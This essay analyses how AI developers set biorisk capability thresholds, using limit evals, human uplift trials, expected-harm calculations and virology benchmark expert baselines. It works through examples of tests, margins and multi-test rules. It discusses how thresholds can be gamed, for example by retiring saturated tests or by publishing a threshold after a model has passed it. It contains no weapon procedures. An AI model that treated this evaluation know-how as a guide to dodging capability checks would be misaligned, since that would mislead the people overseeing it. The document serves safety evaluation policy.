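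The damage criterion combines a size with a likelihood, but it describes the likelihood only as "nontrivial" or "substantial". If those words meant 1% and 10%, for example, both halves of the criterion would give an expected loss of $1 billion. Karnofsky's underlying principle is again that safeguards should prevent more harm than they cost. He also requires the damage to stay high after society has responded. An AI model that made fraud easier might not qualify, because banks could improve their detection before losses became very large.

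Karnofsky thinks two biological abilities plausibly meet the criteria. One is advising a novice on a known weapon. The other is raising several moderately resourced state programmes to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts could reach in 2023. He notes that estimates of the economic damage from COVID-19 run to trillions of dollars, far above his figures. But he had only rough estimates of the likelihoods, and no one had yet published a detailed analysis of the threat models. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

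The result also depends on which harms the developer counts. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether a model substantially simplifies, speeds up or enables work that could cause a pandemic or similar widespread damage, whatever the user intends. The paper describes "bioweapons planning" as too ambiguous and too narrow a subject for a test. Its definition covers harm caused by careless researchers as well as terrorists, so a developer that adopted it would have to test more than how much its model helps attackers.

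### Limit evals and the cheaper tests that lead to them

For the novice threshold, a limit eval might be a trial in which the model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Karnofsky means tests that a developer could run within about a year. A model that passes might still be harmless in practice, because people face fewer obstacles in a controlled setting than outside it. But the developer would have no harder test to settle the question. Karnofsky argues that it should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and adopt the costly safeguards.

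For the expert threshold, he would give people typical of a second-tier weapons programme a safe task that normally requires top specialists. His precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory ran to learn how easily nuclear weapons might spread to more countries. The laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design one without classified information.

A limit eval is too slow and expensive to run on every model, so evaluators also use it to decide which cheaper tests to run. A cheaper test is worth running if it measures an ability a model would need to pass the limit eval. For example, a model that cannot work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through a long project in which experiments often fail.

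Suppose that 10 of 100 models would pass the limit eval. If the cheap test is a true prerequisite, all 10 pass it, and so do perhaps 50 models that would fail the limit eval. None of the 40 models that fail the cheap test would pass the limit eval, so a fail is very reassuring. Of the 60 that pass the cheap test, only 10 (17%) would pass the limit eval, so a pass mainly shows that the developer needs a harder test.

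Failing the cheap test is less reassuring if passing it is not quite a prerequisite for passing the limit eval. If one of the 10 capable models fails it, one of the 41 failures (2.4%) is a capable model. This could happen because the testers did too little elicitation, or because the model helps beginners in a way the questions don't capture, such as looking at photographs of their work and correcting one mistake at a time. A developer should therefore write down why it thinks the limit eval requires the ability in the cheap test, so that critics can look for exceptions.

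Karnofsky wanted developers to sketch limit evals early partly as a backstop, in case models improved quickly and saturated the cheap tests.

### Designing the trial that would convince a sceptic

Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes the same problem from a chief executive's position. The company's model scores among the top 1% of entrants in a biology competition, but sceptics object that the questions only test facts anyone could look up. Experts then write questions that a search engine cannot answer. The UK's AI Safety Institute did this and found that leading models performed as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could search online. Sceptics can still object that laboratory work takes more than knowledge.

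The next test might ask the model to find errors in written laboratory methods, a task on which models at the time did much worse than PhD-level researchers. A pass would not be conclusive either, since a beginner may not know what to ask or may lack the skill to follow good advice. Each pass therefore only leads to a harder test, although a fail at any stage is reassuring. Righetti warned that models might match experts on all existing tests as soon as 2025 or 2026, while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

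Righetti suggests starting with the experiment that would change a sceptic's mind. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, in a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000 and perhaps three months, solve every problem alone, and win a large prize for succeeding. If the AI group did much better, Righetti thinks experts and decision-makers might agree that the model was dangerous enough to justify very costly safeguards.

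Righetti wants such strong evidence partly because the safeguards would burden ordinary users too. He cites Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

He expects objections that the design would cost far more and take far longer than anything companies had announced, and that some versions would be unethical. He suggests a task whose product is defective and could at worst cause mild, treatable symptoms, with an expert ready to intervene. A trusted team working with law enforcement could handle any especially dangerous steps separately. These changes make the trial safer but also less like a real attempt, which gives a sceptic another reason to dismiss a pass.

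People could also disagree about who counts as a non-expert, how hard the task should be, and whether a success rate of 5% would justify drastic action or it should take 50%. The trial would also be hard to interpret if most people in both groups succeeded. That result would be alarming, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the risk, because people could evidently do the task without the model.

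A trial strict enough to convince sceptics will also miss some dangerous models. If a developer takes no precautions until the trial shows that a model is dangerous, the model may be in use for months while the trial runs. Such a trial is therefore better suited to justifying the most expensive precautions than to deciding whether to take any.

Answering Righetti's question about 5% or 50% requires knowing how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, as well as the trial result. A 5% success rate matters much more if a thousand people would try than if two would.

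### From a limit on harm to a limit on uplift

Risk analysts combine these quantities in an estimate of expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, called a risk threshold. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

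Koessler and her co-authors propose that a developer first set the risk threshold. The developer then maps the ways a model could lead to harm and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. They advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They also say that the risk threshold should inform the choice of capability threshold but not mechanically determine it.

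Measuring harm in expected deaths lets a company compare biology with cyberattacks and avoid tolerating far more danger in one than in the other. Koessler and colleagues also criticise companies for asking mainly whether an ability could lead to catastrophe, without asking how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. But if a model's release depends on the company's risk estimate, the company has a reason to produce a low one. Someone must also decide how much expected harm is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to do it.

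Some algebra shows how a limit on harm becomes a tripwire. Let B be the expected yearly harm without the model, and let T be the additional yearly harm that the developer is willing to tolerate. If the model affects only the probability that an attempt succeeds, the highest acceptable uplift ratio (the probability with the model divided by the probability without it) is

maximum uplift ratio = 1 + T ÷ B

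Suppose, with invented figures, that people make ten attempts a year, that each has a 0.1% chance of success, and that a success costs $100 billion. The expected annual harm, B, is then $1 billion. If the tolerable added harm, T, is $500 million a year, the tripwire should be set at a ratio of 1.5. If people make only one attempt a year, B is $100 million and the ratio should be 6. Two analysts who tolerate the same added harm would set very different tripwires if they disagreed about how many people try, and they couldn't find that number by testing the model. If the model also encouraged more people to try, both tripwires would have to be lower.

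In his 2025 study, Righetti works in the other direction, from an assumed uplift to the harm. He estimates that there would be about 12,000 more deaths a year if the share of STEM undergraduates who could complete a difficult laboratory task rose by 10 percentage points. He based this estimate on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. If deaths rose in proportion to uplift, a limit of 1,200 added deaths a year would put the tripwire at one percentage point. The Active Site trial, with about 76 people in each group, could not reliably detect a difference that small.

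### Filling in the numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce these estimates in six steps. Analysts choose a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the method. They break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps in each attempt and the harm a successful attack causes. They estimate each quantity for a world with little or no AI. They then choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.

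The experts give a range as well as a best guess for each quantity. In the final step, called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from these ranges and calculates the harm. The resulting spread of possible harms allows statements such as the paper's example that, if a model scores above some level on a benchmark, analysts can be 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. A developer that attached an action to that statement would have a tripwire derived from harm.

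*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists work on this method among a few publications that have become a foundation for the field. The method has been tried most fully on cyberattacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift in a single scenario. The researchers also tried using language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, and had one expert check those for implausible values.

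### Stages and bottlenecks

Anterola and colleagues apply the method to biology. For their minimum tripwire they use the scenario of a novice with a known weapon, where the companies' wording is most alike, and divide an attack into six stages. If an attacker has to complete every stage, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the stages:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

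Each p is the chance that someone who has completed the earlier stages will complete this one. The condition matters because people skilled enough to get through one laboratory stage are more likely than average to get through the next.

At two of the stages, an attacker could take any of several routes. Such a stage fails only if every route fails, so if the routes are independent its probability is

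p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)

where each r is the chance that one route works, here for a stage with three routes. If each has a 5% chance, the attacker has about a 14% chance of completing the stage. An analysis that considered only one route would give a figure about a third as large.

The next table uses invented figures for a shorter attack with four stages. The main obstacle is information at the first two stages and practical work at the last two.

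| Help from the model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole attack | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Perfect information | 100% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Practical help only | 80% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.8% | 9 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 22.5 |

Perfect information cannot raise the chance of success above 0.5%, because most attackers would still fail at stages 3 and 4. Those stages also have the most room for improvement, because a stage that 80% of people complete can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, while one that 5% complete could improve by a factor of 20.

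Anterola and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why high scores on knowledge tests have not necessarily meant a large rise in real danger. They think the protection is temporary because laboratory automation and better design tools are weakening the practical barriers.

### The proposed floor, and why nobody can apply it yet

The same paper proposes a common floor, a minimum tripwire for every company. The floor would trip if the uplift ratio for the whole attack, taken at the 90th percentile of the simulations, exceeded a value registered in advance and the uplift was concentrated at the bottleneck stages. The paper's example of such a value is the twofold uplift that Anthropic has used as a signal in its own trials.

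Using the 90th percentile makes the rule cautious. Each simulation gives one ratio, and the 90th-percentile ratio exceeds 2 if more than a tenth of the ratios do. The floor could therefore trip when the median ratio is only 1.3 and the experts think a doubling unlikely. Greater uncertainty among the experts makes a trip more likely, which gives a developer a reason to pay for better evidence. By contrast, the example statement from Murray and colleagues requires 90% confidence that damage exceeds a given level, so nine in ten simulations would have to be above that level. Anyone who includes a 90% figure in a tripwire therefore has to specify which of these they mean.

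The condition about bottlenecks is harder to defend. In the table, perfect information multiplies both the chance of success and the expected harm by 2.5, but the floor would not trip because none of the improvement is at a bottleneck. The stated justification is that gains at the informational stages leave the overall probability unchanged. That is true only if most attackers could already complete those stages, and the baseline is the world before generative AI, when beginners may have found them difficult. The condition is still useful in practice, because models now score so high on some tests of information that a rule based on those tests would trip for nearly every new model.

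The twofold value is also not derived from harm. For biology, Anterola and colleagues give no figures for the number of attempts or the harm per success, and a developer needs both to calculate how much uplift is too much. The intended scale of harm also matters. California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the floor is meant for attacks with mass casualties. Anterola and colleagues accept that it would trip too late for some harms that the law already covers.

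They call the floor a target specification because the evidence it requires does not exist. No one has published experts' estimates of the uplift at each bottleneck stage with an explicit baseline and a method that several companies accept. They also found no biological test that was unsaturated, independently validated and covered the whole chain. Uplift trials come closest to covering the chain, but outsiders cannot repeat the ones companies have run.

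Cybersecurity has a test much closer to what they want, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Their lowest cyber tripwire trips when a model's rate of completing all 32 steps is statistically distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and a later evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview recorded six of ten. Even with this test, the method gives unstable numbers. Their two estimates of the chance of success for one type of attack were 60%, from the simulated network, and 8.4%, from multiplying the probabilities for each stage.

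A biological estimate is harder to check because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to compare it with. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. Thirty years without a catastrophic attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 10% a year. Righetti's central estimates for a lone attacker, with and without the AI abilities he describes, are both far below that, so we cannot tell from the historical record which is right.

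The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concerns about a more basic measurement problem, that a credible baseline is hard to set because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates for biology, and Murray's organisation, SaferAI, is in charge of the risk modelling. Anterola and colleagues recommend that the expert panels include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity researchers, because each group knows different barriers.

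### Warning levels before the threshold

In the meantime, developers have to decide what to do about models that seem to be approaching a threshold. A 2026 proposal would keep the existing capability thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, each based on progress at a particular bottleneck.

The argument for these levels is that a threshold defined by the end state, such as the ability to make a weapon, makes "not crossed" the easier verdict to reach. One doubtful stage is enough for that verdict, while "crossed" requires evidence about nearly the whole process, which no one can ethically test.

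A simple calculation supports the claim. Suppose an attack has six stages, and the developer is 80% sure that the model can get a novice through each one. If its doubts about the stages are independent, it should be only 26% sure that the model can get a novice through all six. If the developer declares a threshold crossed only when that is more likely than not, it will decide that this one has not been crossed, despite strong evidence at every stage. Yet a 26% chance that the model can get a novice through the whole attack could easily justify safeguards.

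Companies can add safeguards without declaring a threshold crossed. Anthropic did so in June 2026 with Mythos 5, which it judged fell short of CB-2. But if no rule requires the safeguards, the company can decide differently next time. Warning levels would turn such decisions into commitments. Each level would have a trigger that the developer can measure, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish a stage or how often a person has to correct the model. Once a model reached the trigger, the company would have to explain any decision not to respond.

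The proposal does not include numbers, and its author says they lack the expertise to set them. Progress at one bottleneck may make little difference to the overall chance of a successful attack. In the four-stage example, tripling the success rate at stage 3 alone raises that chance from 0.2% to 0.6%. If every such improvement led to expensive restrictions, developers would soon want to weaken the triggers. The first levels should therefore lead to modest steps, such as a larger trial, closer monitoring of users or stricter vetting for access.

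Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose, but they warn of a dangerous capability level as a whole. A separate threshold for each bottleneck would also show which one was weakening, so the developer could choose a response that protected it.

### What each rule needs

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a useful standard for comparing these rules. A threshold should be specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed it.

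| Rule | What the developer needs beforehand | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit eval (Karnofsky) | A safe task as hard as the real one, and a pass mark | It is too slow for every model, and the pass mark is a judgement |
| Trial to convince sceptics (Righetti) | Agreement on the participants, the task and the success rate that matters | It costs a great deal and may trip after the model is in use |
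| Limit on expected harm (Koessler and colleagues) | Attempts, chance of success and harm without the model; a tolerable level of added harm | Two expert panels could reach very different estimates |
| Common floor (Anterola and colleagues) | Estimates of uplift at each bottleneck stage | The estimates do not exist, and large gains in information may not count |
| Intermediate warning levels | A measure and a trigger value for each bottleneck | It may trip when the overall danger has barely changed |

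Evaluators would agree most easily on a limit eval or a warning level, because each depends on a result they can observe. Expected harm would be the hardest to agree on, because it depends on guesses about how many people will attempt an attack, but it is the only one of the five that gives a reason for putting the line at one number rather than another.

The harm calculation can be useful before anyone has reliable figures for all its parts. The number of attempts and the harm per success scale the result equally whichever stage improves, so they cancel out when an analyst compares stages. Experts who disagree widely about the total risk could therefore still agree on which stages are the bottlenecks. A developer can use that agreement to choose what to test, run safe trials of the hardest stages and attach warning levels to the results. To decide how large an uplift should stop a release,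 the developer still has to estimate the number of attempts and the harm per success, and state how much added harm it would accept.

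## What benchmark score should count as a tripwire?

Question benchmarks are the only biorisk tests cheap enough to run on every new model. To turn one into a tripwire, a developer has to choose a score, usually the one human experts get. The reasoning is that a novice with no specialist to ask could instead ask a model that answers as well as a specialist.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and its expert line

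The best-known expert baseline comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, such as growing tissue and troubleshooting failed experiments. SecureBio chose methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

Virologists who had doctorates or were close to finishing them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one. A random guess has a one in 16 chance of being right when there are four statements, and about a one in 1,000 chance when there are ten.

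SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities with internet access. A developer could set its tripwire at that average, at a strong expert's score or at the best expert's score. OpenAI uses 31%, which it estimates is higher than 80% of the experts' scores. The choice affects which model crosses the tripwire first. GPT-4o, an early OpenAI model, had already matched the median virologist, according to Cai's talk on SecureBio's work, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, above both the expert average and OpenAI's 31%. A later OpenAI model scored 52.0% before its release, and SecureBio found that it had outperformed every expert who took the test.

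Scores have continued to rise. SecureBio measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, the highest it had seen. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for its predecessor. These figures are not strictly comparable, because SecureBio excludes refused questions and xAI ran its own test. OpenAI measured 55.8% for Astra on the test, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct.

Models that anyone can download have also outscored the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 such models, including the company's own Beam, on the 107 text-only questions in VCT-V2, a revised version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions, Beam scored 52%, and the highest-scoring model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

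### What passing the expert line showed

Ho and Berg (2025) wrote a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which covered the tests of eight companies. They concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is very ambiguous.

Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative than the other two tests that companies reported most often. Many questions in one of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, covers general research skills and draws on published material. They thought the claim that models could help amateurs was especially credible if models beat experts on VCT. Even so, they were reluctant to infer uplift from any multiple-choice test.

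One reason for caution is that a virologist who scores 22% also has years of laboratory practice, which a novice with a higher-scoring model still lacks. In each question, a specialist has also already noticed the problem and described the relevant details, whereas a beginner might not notice that anything was wrong. Cai points out that VCT covers only single exchanges, whereas a person learning a method would ask for help many times.

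A small trial by Reflection AI suggests how wide the gap may be between a model's benchmark score and what novices can do with it. The company gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to write a plan for a difficult virology task, using either Beam or Kimi K3, another downloadable model. Both models score more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only virology questions, yet 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, which was most of the Kimi K3 group's total.

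Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too weak to establish that. It had no comparison group working without a model. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a group of ten would still have no successes about 35% of the time.

Once models outscored experts, there was one less reason to think they were safe. Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons, but considered the decision largely justified. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology when it released the model later that year, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

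Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out the risk, and an expert line is best used to mark that point. A developer whose model scores above it should be required either to have safeguards in place or to produce better evidence that they are unnecessary. For that purpose, 31% is probably too high. A model that scored 28% would be below OpenAI's line but would still outperform the average virologist, so its score probably shouldn't reassure anyone.

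### Where the published numbers come from

OpenAI uses four tests for its High level. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results, with the adjusted score counting refusals as correct.

| Test | OpenAI's line | Where the line comes from | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended: 108 questions on errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 41.4% | 45.4% |
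| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting: 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench: 156 questions on errors in unpublished methods | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates | 48.4% | 63.5% |

All four lines come from human performance, but some are more demanding than others. The 80% line reflects a vote among experts, and a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. The TroubleshootingBench line depends on only 12 experts. Their 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two of them could move the line by several points.

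None of these thresholds is based on an estimate of harm. OpenAI chose tests of laboratory troubleshooting because it thinks practical skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, but this doesn't explain why the danger should begin at the 80th percentile of experts.

OpenAI publishes each threshold alongside the score and does not state when it chose the threshold. The virology figure is the easiest to check, because the expert results have been public since 2025. But Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear thresholds for individual tests. If they were right, OpenAI first published 31% as a threshold after o3 had passed it.

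OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction for the Critical level, and Astra is below the threshold on all of them. One measures how well a model predicts the effect of small changes to a human protein, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. The threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI based the thresholds for three of the tests, including this one, on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. OpenAI was working on replacements for its older Critical tests before it began testing Astra, but it does not say whether it had settled the new thresholds by then.

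Other companies publish less that readers can check. xAI uses VCT to test whether a model has reached a safety threshold, and reports that Grok 4.6 is below its thresholds for knowledge with harmful uses, but the biology section of its model card gives no number for those thresholds. Grok 4.6's VCT score is more than double the line OpenAI uses for the same test.

A company also cannot safely apply a threshold set on another company's version of a test. xAI reports 79.6% for Grok 4.6 on open-ended ProtocolQA, and 87.0% for the older Grok 4.5. Astra scored 41.4% on OpenAI's version. Differences in the questions or the marking probably explain much of so large a gap between the two companies' results. If xAI adopted OpenAI's 54% threshold without adopting its marking, xAI might be applying a very different standard.

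Long-form answers are even harder to interpret. Ho and Berg examined an Anthropic trial that compared people using Claude Opus 4 with people using only the internet. Anthropic's threshold for significant added risk was a fivefold improvement. The internet group scored 25%, so the Claude group would have needed 125% to reach the threshold, and Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went that high. World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test with 96 free-form questions, has a clearer reference point in the average score of biologists with doctorates, which was less than 14%. Beam scored 37.9%.

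Beam scored above the human reference on all four knowledge tests that Reflection AI ran. The company still rates Beam's effect on biological risk as Limited, because the rating depends on comparison with similar downloadable models. This moving baseline has greater consequences for downloadable models, because a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

### Leaving a margin below the dangerous level

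*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) argues that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. It compares 12 companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, nobody can judge whether a margin is wide enough.

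The tripwire's margin has to cover the possibility that the model may improve between tests and that users may get more out of it than the testers did. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer attempts could reveal more ability.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds deal with the first gap by giving warning before the next full assessment. Where to set an alert therefore depends on how fast scores rise and how often the company tests. Under an earlier version of its framework, Google aimed to run an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Ho and Berg noted that the replacement version seemed to lack such figures.

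The position of the alert can be written as

alert line = danger line − (rise per release × releases of warning needed) − allowance for imperfect testing

On OpenAI's protein test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and its successor, Astra, scored 0.40. Suppose 0.60 is the dangerous level and scores keep rising by 0.10 per release. The next model would score 0.50 and the one after it 0.60. To get one release of warning, OpenAI would have to set the alert at 0.50. If it chose 0.55, the next model would not trigger the alert and the one after it would already be dangerous.

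Allowing 0.05 for users who get more out of the model than testers do would lower the alert to 0.45. If the safeguards took two releases to build, the alert would have to be 0.35, and Astra would already have tripped it.

A margin of one release may not give a company much time. OpenAI published its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and for Astra eight weeks later, on September 3. A company that needs six months to prepare its safeguards should calculate the margin in months, then count how many releases it expects in that time.

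The calculation assumes steady progress, but scores can stall or fall. On another of OpenAI's Critical tests, the same two models scored 0.529 and 0.528. SecureBio recorded a fall from 67.6% to 61.6% on World-Class Biology. A cautious developer would use the largest recent rise instead of the average. This would cause more false alarms, so the developer should restrict release only when a score reaches the danger line.

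### When every new model passes

A test is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish between models, but companies sometimes use the word earlier. Anthropic described VCT as saturated in 2025 because its model had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was only 43.8%. Later scores have supported their view. VCT could still distinguish between models, although comparing them with the expert baseline could no longer distinguish between the strongest ones.

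SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model scored higher than every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. On one of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 of the downloadable models that Reflection AI compared also exceeded the human reference score. A tripwire set at that score would stop all 13 models without showing which was the most dangerous.

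A tripwire can also stop having any effect because the developer has already taken the action it triggers. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025, did the same for all three GPT-5.6 models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and did so again for Astra two months later. When another model crosses the tripwire, the result helps justify keeping the existing safeguards but requires no further action. This is acceptable if the safeguards are strong enough for any model in the High class. If they are not, models could become much more useful to novices without crossing another tripwire, because OpenAI's next level, Critical, describes help to experts or a model that does the work itself.

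The developer then has to decide whether to replace the test or treat the ability as present. A harder test gives new information, but if a model passes the old test and fails the new one, the developer can report a result below the threshold even though the model is no safer than before.

OpenAI's four High tests show how this could happen. Astra passed three of them, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated. If it retired them without replacing them, Astra would have passed one of the two remaining tests. A company whose tripwire was a majority of passes would go from a clear trip to a tie by removing the tests on which its models did best.

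The reason for retiring a test should determine whether earlier passes still count. OpenAI retired one of its Critical tests partly because a label in the test environment revealed how many correct answers each question had. If a model had passed that test by reading the label, it would be reasonable to discard the pass. But if models pass a test because they have learned the material, the developer should treat that ability as present and keep the safeguards until more direct evidence shows that they are unnecessary. OpenAI allows for such evidence, noting that further wet-lab studies may change its conclusion about Astra.

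When a developer introduces a new version of a benchmark, it can run both versions on the same model to check that the standard has not changed. SecureBio did this with Astra, which scored 57.8% on the original VCT and 57.7% on VCT-V2. But this check does not show where to set a higher threshold. Once models outperform every available expert, the developer has to base the next threshold on something else, such as how well novices perform in a laboratory when they use the model.

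### Requiring several passes

A single benchmark can set off a tripwire wrongly because its questions may have leaked into the training data or its marking may be faulty. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking software treat correct answers as missing. Each test is also narrow. Cai explains that SecureBio designs each evaluation to measure one ability and combines several to cover a route to harm. These are both reasons to require a model to pass more than one test before a developer takes a costly step.

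The drawback is that more dangerous models get through. Suppose there are four tests like the one in the earlier worked example, and 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones pass each test. If the results are independent and the starting probability of danger is 10%, the possible rules compare as follows.

| The wire trips after | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Probability of danger if it trips | If it does not |
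|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one pass | 0.2% | 59% | 16% | 0.04% |
| Two passes | 2.7% | 18% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Three passes | 18% | 2.7% | 77% | 2.0% |
| Four passes | 59% | 0.2% | 97% | 6.2% |

Requiring all four passes makes a trip almost conclusive evidence of danger, but misses more than half of the dangerous models. A model that doesn't trip this rule still has a 6.2% probability of being dangerous, compared with 2.0% under the three-pass rule. If safeguards are worth having whenever that probability exceeds 5%, only the three-pass rule brings it low enough to leave them off.

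Results on real tests are correlated, since a model that is good at one kind of laboratory troubleshooting is likely to be good at another. If the four tests always agreed, every rule would miss 20% of dangerous models, however many passes it required. The true figures probably lie between those for full independence and those for full agreement.

Requiring a pass on every test also means that a single fail stops the tripwire from triggering. For Astra, that fail would be on ProtocolQA. Its questions introduce artificial errors into published methods, and Ho and Berg doubted how closely these resemble real errors. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct published version. If all four passes were required, failing ProtocolQA would have outweighed passing VCT and the two tests designed to capture unpublished, practical knowledge.

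A better rule would depend on what the tests measure. If several tests cover the same bottleneck, a pass on any one of them should be enough to suggest that the model can help there, unless the developer finds a fault in that test. If the tests cover different bottlenecks, an attacker may need help with all of them, which is a reason to require a pass at each before taking the most expensive action. The developer also has to decide in advance how to treat a bottleneck with no good test. Counting the missing test as a fail would mean that a tripwire requiring a pass at every bottleneck could never trip, so the developer should assume that the model can help there until there is evidence that it can't.

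## How much help in a human trial should count as a tripwire?

Once a model outscores the available experts on written questions, its developer can learn more by measuring how much the model improves people's performance. In these uplift trials, the tripwire is an amount of help, such as a doubled score, ten more successes in every hundred people, or a week saved. Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one, although Ho and Berg also mention a trial for Meta's Llama 3.

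### Anthropic's planning trial

In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Two outside firms supplied the participants, whom Anthropic describes as novices, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic compared the model with the internet because it considers the internet the most easily accessible alternative.

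Anthropic set two thresholds: an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. The internet group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53×. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70×.

Both results were below the lower line, but only Sonnet 4's reassured Anthropic. The company judged Opus 4's result too close to the line to rule out the danger, and released the model with stricter safeguards.

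The small size of the trial supports that caution. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13 points for the internet group and 63% ± 13 points for the Opus 4 group. If those margins are standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the true uplift could plausibly be between about 1.8× and 3.6×. The 2.8× line is near the middle of that range. The ratio also depends heavily on the internet group's score. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% from the Opus 4 group would have been an uplift of 2.8×.

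### A line that no model could reach

Ho and Berg questioned the upper line because it required a score of 125%. If the rubric's maximum is 100%, the highest possible uplift was 4×, so no model, however dangerous, could have crossed the line.

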